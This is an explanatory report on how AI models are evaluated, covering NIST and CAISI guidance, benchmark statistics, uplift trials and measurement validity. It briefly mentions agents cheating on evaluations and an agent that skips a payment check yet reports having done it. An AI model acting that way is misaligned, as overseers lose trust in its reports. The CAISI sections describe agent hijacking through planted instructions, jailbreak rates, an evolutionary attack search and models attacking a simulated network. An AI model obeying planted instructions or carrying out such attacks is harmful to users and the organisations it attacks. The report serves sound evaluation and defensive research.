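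The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions. In the simple version above, each question has one difficulty that applies to every language model. If one developer's training data contained the answer to a hard question, that question would be easy for that developer's model alone, and the formula cannot represent this. NIST says that evaluators can check some of the assumptions against the data, and that doing so can expose faults in a benchmark.

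### Where the questions come from

Every interval for generalised accuracy also assumes that the questions represent a larger, definable population. Neither more runs nor a better formula can justify that assumption. A pollster can draw names at random from an electoral roll, but there is no such list of chemistry questions. Benchmark developers usually write or collect questions and then remove the ones they consider too easy or unclear.

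Suppose half of all the relevant questions are easy and half are hard, and a model answers 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones correctly. Its generalised accuracy is 75%. If a benchmark contains three times as many hard questions as easy ones, the model's expected score is 67.5%. With 10,000 questions, the margin of error would be only 0.9 points, so the interval would almost certainly exclude the true figure of 75%.

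Similar questions also make a score more uncertain. If the 200 questions are 40 groups of five near-copies, a model that gets one right will probably get the other four right. In the worst case, the evaluator effectively has only 40 independent questions, and the margin is about 13 points instead of 6. This is one reason the Network recommends diverse test items.

The chemical company can avoid much of this difficulty. If its staff already send questions to a help desk, it can define the population as last year's questions, draw 200 at random and have chemists write reference answers. The interval would then apply to the kind of questions its staff ask, as long as next year's resemble last year's. Defining such a population is much harder for a general-purpose model, whose users may ask about anything.

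### Models with the same average

NIST accepted comments on AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 but did not plan to publish them. Most of the comments available to the public are therefore ones that commenters posted themselves, such as a letter from the privacy group EPIC. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to treat behavioural safety as a separate subject of evaluation. It also asks NIST to consider people who rely on evaluation results but have no technical training, since insurers and certification bodies may use the results.

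The Princeton University researchers made a more detailed argument, that average accuracy hides how consistently a system performs. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, in more than 500 benchmark runs. They ran each task five times and also varied the wording of instructions, changed data formats and simulated technical faults. Their twelve measures fall under four headings:

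- Consistency: the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- Robustness: its performance holds up when conditions change.
- Predictability: it can tell which tasks it is likely to fail.
- Safety: its failures do little harm.

The same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on another. Agents often handled technical faults but could fail when the researchers rephrased a request without changing its meaning. Most could not predict which tasks they would complete. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly.

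The steady and erratic models in the table above both average 75%, but the steady model answers 75% of the questions correctly in all five runs, while the erratic one does this for only about 24% of them. A company could learn which tasks the steady model can't do and give them to a person, but it would have to check everything the erratic model does. The Princeton researchers similarly argue that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

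They call their findings preliminary and based on few benchmarks, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they tested. They also slightly overstate their case when they describe the four dimensions as independent of capability. If an agent is right 75% of the time on every task, its results will differ in up to 37.5% of pairs of runs, but at 99% accuracy they can differ in at most about 2%. High enough accuracy therefore makes an agent fairly consistent under the conditions of the test. It does not guarantee that the agent will handle different wording, and the failures in the remaining 1% of runs could still be serious.

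The researchers also found that mistakes in a benchmark can distort these measures more than they distort accuracy. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, predictability scores improved for almost all agents. An agent that was confident and right had looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong.

In its draft, NIST already concedes much of the argument. As the Princeton researchers acknowledge, NIST says that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. It identifies the randomness of a model's answers as a source of variation, recommends considering results for individual items as well as averages, and describes measuring worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice. It also warns that the statistical analysis may not account for changes in prompt format or the test environment. In their CAISI post, Keller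 and colleagues list how to distinguish worst-case from average performance as an open question.

NIST and the Princeton researchers still disagree, largely about what to require. NIST treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want every protocol to include repeated runs. Their case is strong for agents that act without supervision. NIST's own statistical report also supports it, since one run per question would not have revealed the difference between the two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. But a company that only wants to rule out a clearly worse model may do better to spend the same money on more questions.

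Repeated runs don't show how much harm a failure does, because an accuracy score counts all errors equally, as does ARIA's count of violations. The Princeton researchers had a language model check the agents' full transcripts against rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, and rate how serious each violation was. On τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. Other evaluators need the transcripts to repeat such a check. NIST's draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

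## What has NIST tested in frontier models?

CAISI, which drafted NIST's guidance on benchmarks, also tests models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST's website. The earlier institute developed "risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms" for advanced AI, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). One of its drafts advised developers on preventing deliberate misuse of their models.

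The new name came with a different purpose. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST listed five focus areas for CAISI, none of which mentions safety: helping AI spread through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt US AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting US AI from adversaries.

NIST's tests of frontier models have changed less than their purpose. In late 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They looked mainly at biology, hacking and software development, and compared each model with earlier ones. On 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45% and the best earlier model 35%, a difference of four challenges, which is too small a lead to conclude much about hacking in general. The US institute also found that publicly known jailbreaks got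 past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. CAISI still tests for dangerous capabilities in cyber, chemistry and biology, and it chairs a taskforce on these risks whose members include the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy.

CAISI's agreements with leading developers give it privileged access to models before and after release. The agreements also waive the terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to break the safeguards, and they provide for sharing the results confidentially. Confidentiality probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but it also means that the public learns less about the American models CAISI sees early than about the Chinese models it publishes reports on.

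Other governments also moved away from the word "safety". Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development.

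The Network completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. The guide gives advice on benchmarks and warns that a model may run in a degraded state, for instance if a provider has compressed it to save money. Evaluators should check that their results roughly match published ones before they trust any new finding. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes companion pieces by other members. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation, except details that would help someone build a weapon or let developers train on the test. France's institute argued that evaluators short of money should first establish which decision a result could change.

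### Chinese models against American ones

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best US model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks.

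The security results were much more lopsided. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which somebody plants malicious instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a task for its user. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on US frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login credentials. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

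The 8% rate is for only one technique, so it is a lower bound on how vulnerable the US models were. CAISI has since built a system that partly addresses this problem. According to NIST, the system uses an evolutionary method to search for effective attacks, varying them and building on those that work best, and measures how much effort a successful attack takes. Effort is a better measure than the success rate of a fixed attack because real attackers also adapt. NIST says that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand adaptive attackers.

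Lutnick said the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The hijacking results give some support to that claim, at least for a company that planned to use those DeepSeek models as agents, but the performance results don't, because solving fewer problems doesn't make a model more dangerous. The statement also raises the question of whether CAISI is neutral, because it belongs to a department that wants other countries to buy American AI.

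CAISI's later findings were less one-sided. In 2025 it found that one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, released on 1 May 2026, reports that the new model was cheaper than the closest US competitor on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

### Eight months behind, or two?

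CAISI's main conclusion was that DeepSeek V4 Pro's capabilities lagged the frontier by about eight months. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains. The table shows the share of tasks solved on six of them, and the combined score with its 95% interval.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
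| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% | – |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 73% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% | 90% |
| Combined score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI combined the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model one ability score and each task one difficulty score, as in the simple version of the statistical model in NIST AI 800-3. CAISI scaled the ability scores so that each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are $3^{460/200}$, or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of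 solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

In DeepSeek's own published results, its model was about as good as US models released two months earlier. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure for GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The difference came largely from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's model was close to the leaders in science and mathematics, but far behind on hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs.

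CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop those on which the Chinese model did well. But it still had to decide which benchmarks to include, and it weighted the five domains equally. Weighting mathematics more heavily would have shortened the lag. The ±28-point interval does not account for that choice of weights.

The assumption of a single ability also fits poorly here. It implies that Claude Opus 4.6, which has the higher combined score, is more likely than DeepSeek's model to solve any given task. But DeepSeek's model did slightly better on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics. A company that wants a model for engineering calculations should look at the separate benchmark results and ignore the eight-month figure.

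DeepSeek's model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and 44% on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell just as far, from 73% to 41%. Training a model to do well on public tests could produce such a drop, but PortBench may also be harder, and it favours the strongest models. The figures don't rule out contamination, but they give no sign that it affected DeepSeek's model more than GPT-5.4 mini.

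### Censorship in two languages

CAISI had tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* calls it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind leading US models.

The scores support this for hacking and software. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Claude Opus 4. However, it beat both in one mathematics competition, scoring 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8% and Claude Opus 4's 82.2%. CAISI also described Kimi K2 Thinking's gains over DeepSeek V3.1 as modest, particularly in cyber. That is right for Cybench, where the two had the same score, but Kimi K2 Thinking led by 50.5% to 36.7% on the other cyber benchmark.

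In the same evaluation, CAISI carried out the Action Plan's instruction to measure alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It asks a model a set of questions and calculates the average percentage of the party's talking points that the answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese but 7% in English, so a single figure for the model's censorship would be misleading unless its definition specified the language. CAISI had also added questions since its DeepSeek report, and warned readers not to compare scores between the two reports. TREC had the same difficulty comparing scores when its topics changed from year to year.

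### An attack on a simulated company

In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI tested a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3, this time only for its ability to attack computer systems. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete, working attack. Shen reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading US models.

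The agencies also gave the model access to a simulated corporate network and counted how many steps of a long attack it completed. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2, which the agencies had considered the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, reached step 11, and the leading US models averaged 28.5. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts only rank the models and understate the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models.

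Four publicly available models with closed weights had completed the whole attack in earlier tests. The two best succeeded in six and seven of ten attempts. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but far too few to rank these two, because a model that succeeds seven times in ten could plausibly have a true success rate from about 40% to 90%.

The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone had directed it to and given it initial network access. They also reported that its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting these attacks. The capability is the more important finding for an open-weight model, because users who run the model on their own computers can try to train the safeguards away, and the developer can't withdraw downloaded copies.

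The conclusion is more useful than the comparison with US models. A small company with poor defences gains little from knowing that Kimi K3 is well behind its American rivals, since the model may already be good enough to break into the company's systems.

### Measuring what a person can do with a model

All these tests measure what a model does by itself. For some dangers, the more relevant question is how much a model helps a person who already has the internet and perhaps some training. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) define human uplift studies as studies that measure how access to AI affects human performance, through randomised controlled trials or similar methods. Researchers divide volunteers into two groups at random, give only one of them the model, and set both the same task. If $p_1$ is the success rate with the model and $p_0$ the rate without it, the measurand is

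$$U = p_1 - p_0$$

Without random assignment, part of the difference in results could come from the people rather than the model, because those who choose to use a model may be more skilled or motivated than those who don't.

Even a well-run trial measures uplift relative to a particular alternative. A model may add a lot for someone with only a textbook and little for someone with a search engine. The alternative also changes over time. Search engines now include AI features, so a control group that uses those features is no longer working without AI.

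*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common framework for such trials. Its first four principles are kinds of validity taken from the social sciences. In an uplift study, these concern whether the statistics support a difference, whether the model caused it, whether the task represents the skill of interest, and whether the result holds for other people and settings. The fifth principle covers transparency, repeatability and verification.

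NIST published SP 2400-801, its draft guidance on uplift studies, on 24 November 2026. Neither NIST AI 800-2 nor the Network's guide covers such studies. Agreement on method would be particularly valuable for them because few teams will ever repeat one. A trial with human volunteers can take months, whereas a laboratory can rerun a benchmark overnight.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports the results of a large uplift trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Together, the tasks resemble part of the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could use both the internet and leading language models.

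About four people (5.2%) in the group using language models completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) in the group using the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

The null result is still evidence against a large effect. About 95% of the novices with access to the mid-2025 models failed, so the models did not turn them into competent virologists. If access had raised the success rate to 30%, a trial of this size would almost certainly have detected it.

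It doesn't show that the uplift was zero. The estimated difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of

$$-1.4 \pm 1.96 \times 3.8 \approx -1.4 \pm 7.5$$

The true effect could therefore be anywhere from a drop of about 9 points to a rise of about 6. A 6-point rise would nearly double the internet group's 6.6% success rate, which would matter a great deal if the task were making a weapon. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

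The individual tasks showed some hint of an effect. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best reading is probably that the models helped a little with some steps, but that the trial was too small to establish this.

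The result also applies only to the people and models in the trial. An experienced biologist might gain more from a model than a novice does, because the biologist can tell good suggestions from bad ones, or might gain less, because the biologist has little to learn from it. The models were more than half a year old when the paper appeared. Developers now release new ones every few months, so many users will have stopped using the models tested in any trial this long. The same trial with current models could produce a different result, so a developer can't cite the 2025 trial as evidence that a 2026 model is safe.

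### DualChem

On 28 October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI (whose newest name is abbreviated CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 chemistry questions, on subjects including molecular design and synthesis, that experts wrote or selected and reviewers with doctorates checked. Earlier benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests, while DualChem's questions are realistic and their answers could be used for good or bad purposes. Scale keeps the data private to prevent contamination.

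Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the team also wanted to know how much a language model could help a novice. No novices took part, so the accuracy score is only a proxy for that. Someone who gets a correct answer may still fail in the laboratory, as nearly everyone did in the trial by Hong and colleagues. Wrong answers would also mislead a novice more than a chemist, who would notice more of them.

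The same accurate answer could help a drug company or a poisoner, so which questions the models answered is more informative than how accurate they were. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dual-use, it answered in most cases. Sehwag had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also differed considerably from the experts'.

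### Why conduct gets less attention

DualChem is unusual because it tests part of a model's judgement. Most of CAISI's published work measures whether a model can do something (write an exploit, solve a mathematics problem) or whether an outsider can make it misbehave. The censorship scores and the answers to malicious requests measure how a model behaves, but only in response to particular questions. CAISI has also published research on agents that cheat on evaluations. None of these tests establishes whether a model pursues its user's aims when nobody is checking.

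For the agent that pays a company's suppliers, a hijacking test could show whether hidden text in an invoice makes the agent send money to a thief. A capability test could show whether it can match invoices with orders. Neither test would measure how often the agent skips this check and then reports having done it.

CAISI explains its scope mainly by saying that the government assigned it this work. In its March presentation, NIST matched each group of tests to an item in the AI Action Plan, which calls for evaluations related to national security, evaluations of Chinese frontier models, and a better science of measurement. The Plan also calls for CAISI to look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. According to Scale's head of policy, the government even chose chemistry for DualChem.

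The last of the three general tasks would let CAISI study conduct more closely, so the mandate alone doesn't explain the gap. The difficulty of studying conduct is probably another reason. The Network's guide draws a good deal on CAISI's draft. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The Network (NAAIMES) calls the excluded areas important and says it may cover them in future publications.

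Testing capability first also makes sense. If tests convincingly show that a model can't carry out a cyberattack, it is less urgent to know whether the model would attempt one. But four models had completed the simulated attack by July 2026, so inability is no longer a reassurance for them. How they use the capability depends on their safeguards, the people who direct them, and their own conduct.

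## Can the properties of a general-purpose model be defined well enough to measure?

Conduct is hard to test partly because nobody has stated exactly which quantity a test of it should determine. Several critics of AI evaluation think the trouble goes deeper than a shortage of good tests, and that it affects capability too. Put together, their arguments amount to the strongest objection to NIST's premise:

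1. A measurement needs a measurand, and the definition of a measurand includes the conditions, such as the temperature of a steel rod.
2. For an AI system, the conditions include the task, the users and the setting, because its performance depends on all three.
3. The developer of a general-purpose model does not fix these conditions. The users do, after its release.
4. "Safe" or "capable", without further qualification, therefore names no quantity that a test could measure.

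Suppose a chatbot gives sound advice in 99% of conversations about cooking and 80% of conversations about medicines. The overall share of sound advice is

$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k$$

where $s_k$ is the share for conversations of type $k$ and $w_k$ is that type's share of all conversations. If one conversation in ten is about medicines, $S$ is 97.1%. If six in ten are, it is 87.6%. Each figure is right for its own users, but neither is the chatbot's safety as such.

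Despite this objection, a hospital could get a well-defined quantity by taking the weights $w_k$ from its own records. But nobody can convert a model's score on cooking into its score on medicines the way metrologists convert a rod's length from one temperature to another. The objection is therefore strongest against general claims, such as a developer's statement that a model is safe.

### A museum of everything

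*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no dataset can show progress towards a general ability, because every dataset is "inherently specific, finite and contextual". The paper compares general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to show everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots and another for things that can tickle you, and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. The paper's main examples are ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks, which researchers used to track progress towards general vision and general language understanding.

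Raji and colleagues argue that researchers developed common-task evaluation for narrow practical jobs such as speech recognition, where anyone could check whether the test resembled the job, but there is no such job to compare with a test of "language understanding". They add that benchmark developers seldom chose tasks based on a theory of the ability being tested, and mostly used what was easily available. They cite Kiri Wagstaff's complaint that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology.

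A finite test can represent a much larger population, but the developers of a general benchmark, like those of the chemistry exam, usually have no defined population to sample. Models have become far more general since 2021, which has made the tests harder to design because they must now represent more uses.

### From a concept to an instrument

Social scientists have long measured things as hard to pin down as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, argue that evaluators of AI face the same kind of problem and should borrow the same method. They adapt a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier, and work through the example of measuring how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups:

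- The background concept is everything that people might mean by demeaning text.
- The systematised concept is an explicit definition. The evaluator picks particular groups, such as women or people over 40, and lists observable patterns, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The amount of demeaning text in an output is the number of times these patterns occur.
- The instrument is the procedure for counting. It includes the annotators, their written guidelines and the rule for adding up the counts.
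- The measurements are the numbers that the instrument produces for a particular set of outputs.

An output that compares older workers to animals twice and to a disease once would score 3. People can then challenge either the definition behind the score or the instrument that produced it. Someone with a disability might object that the definition's list omits slurs, or the habit of calling disabled people "inspirational". An auditor might find that a bug in the instrument leaves one pattern out of the total. Wallach and colleagues want to keep these debates separate so that people without technical training can take part in the one about definitions. They also want evaluators to consider how others will use the scores. A company that blocked every high-scoring output, for example, might block text that disabled people had requested about their own lives.

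They say that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument, and give mathematical reasoning as one example. The developers of the MATH benchmark started from problem-solving ability, while those of FrontierMath had in mind what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other even if neither is flawed.

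This method answers part of the objection by turning a vague word into something countable. But Wallach and colleagues also require the evaluator to specify the population of outputs and how to sample from it, and to check validity again whenever the instrument is used in a new context. An evaluator could finish that work for a chatbot that only handles bank customers' questions, but people keep using general-purpose models in new contexts, so the evaluator would have to keep checking validity.

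### Faults in 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark developers had dealt with such problems. They searched the proceedings of leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models.

| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
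|---|---|
| The paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| The benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| The developers took all items from readily available data | 12.3% |
| The developers took some items from readily available data | A further 27.0% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
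| The paper presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Convenient data can bias a result in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers.

The review shows that developers often fail to justify their benchmarks, but an unjustified benchmark may still be valid. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat uncertain. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review did not cover private tests such as CAISI's.

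CAISI accepts much of this criticism. Keller and colleagues list 21 open questions in measurement science and write that some evaluators' results are "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting". They ask how evaluators can establish construct validity, how much the choice of prompts affects results, and how to include users, experts and the public, whom developers and researchers seldom consult. They also use Wallach and colleagues' vocabulary when they ask how to "systematize" productivity gains from AI in different domains.

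They thus concede that a score depends on test conditions and that evaluators often ignore this, but not that general properties are undefinable. In their questions, they assume that there is a suitable property to measure and that better methods will measure it. None of the questions is about who should choose a definition when people want different ones.

### Thermometers came before temperature

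People can begin measuring a property before they can define it precisely. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how people built useful thermometers long before anyone could say exactly what temperature was. They began with the sensation of hot and cold, and with instruments that showed which of two things was hotter but gave no numbers. To make a scale, they needed events that always happen at the same temperature, such as water freezing, but they couldn't check that the temperature was the same without a thermometer.

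Thermometers with different fluids also disagreed between the fixed points, because the fluids do not expand in the same way. Physicists could not find out which fluid expanded evenly without already knowing the true temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then derived a definition of temperature from the theory of heat, and physicists used that definition to correct the air thermometers. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration, in which each stage uses an imperfect standard to build a better one.

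If the critics' first step had been required in 1700, nobody could have started measuring temperature. Regnault's test needs no definition of the property, so evaluators can apply it to AI now by checking whether different tests of the same property agree.

The history of thermometry doesn't guarantee that measuring models will succeed. Temperature turned out to be a single quantity, and things left in contact reach the same temperature whatever they are made of. "Capability" and "safety" may not turn out to be like this. Developers also train their models on tasks that resemble the tests, which can raise their scores, and mercury thermometers had no equivalent problem.

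Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one degree Celsius always means the same difference in temperature, but nobody has a measure on which one more point always means the same gain in AI capability. Lewis thinks benchmark scores can still show roughly which of two models is better. That puts AI evaluation near the stage of early instruments without numbers, which were already useful for comparing things.

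### Two working measures of general capability

A second reply comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he inferred a general ability behind the marks. Psychometricians, who design and analyse psychological tests, can estimate that ability without fully defining it if they have many tests whose results correlate.

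The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to AI. The research group Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. In the method that Epoch introduced in 2025, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three from a table of published scores. The table can have gaps, because two models that never took the same test can be compared through others that took both. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, much as the Celsius scale relied on freezing and boiling water.

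A single overall score can hide differences between models on specific kinds of tasks. In a 2026 comparison, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as its unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model should succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR has people do the tasks and times them, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time $t$. The curve can be written as

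$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model should succeed on 25% of 24-hour tasks and 80% of 2-hour tasks. Someone who needs an 80% success rate would therefore say that its horizon is 2 hours.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's estimates on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

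One reason is that models outgrow the tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the original tasks took people 8 hours or less, so METR has to keep building longer ones, which is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

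Another reason is that software can't score every kind of work. METR's update included tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

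The time people take to complete a task is also an uneven scale for measuring how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

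The trend in METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the individual values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a model with a measured horizon of 10 hours could have a true horizon of about 4 to 23 hours. That uncertainty is tolerable for tracking progress, but less so for a rule with a threshold at 12 hours.

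These measures are successes for the psychometric approach, and they refute the claim that general capability cannot be measured. But neither can yet replace testing a model for a particular use. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the top two models on its index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

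### Does good conduct carry over between tests?

A general measure depends on correlation. Suppose any two tests of a property correlate at $r$. An evaluator who averages $k$ of them gets a result that correlates with the average of another $k$ such tests at

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

When $r$ is 0.7, the averages of two sets of four tests correlate at 0.9, so it hardly matters which four the evaluator picks. When $r$ is 0.1, each set needs 81 tests to reach the same correlation. When $r$ is zero, the average of one set doesn't help predict the average of another, however many tests they contain.

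*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on which case applies. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what their developers said they measured, and dropped eight that could not rank models reliably. They then checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models similarly, which is close to what Regnault did with thermometers.

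Capability tests mostly ranked models in the same order. Tests of different capabilities agreed nearly as well as tests of the same capability, so tests of "knowledge" and "reasoning" may be measuring much the same thing. Correlations between tests of the same safety property were often weak, and many were near zero or negative for refusal of harmful requests, detection of unsafe content, and bias.

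A bias benchmark's results for gender resembled its own results for race more than they resembled another benchmark's results for gender. If gender bias were a stable property of a model, different benchmarks for it should agree. Test format also predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept being tested did.

Some safety benchmarks seem to measure capability. One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

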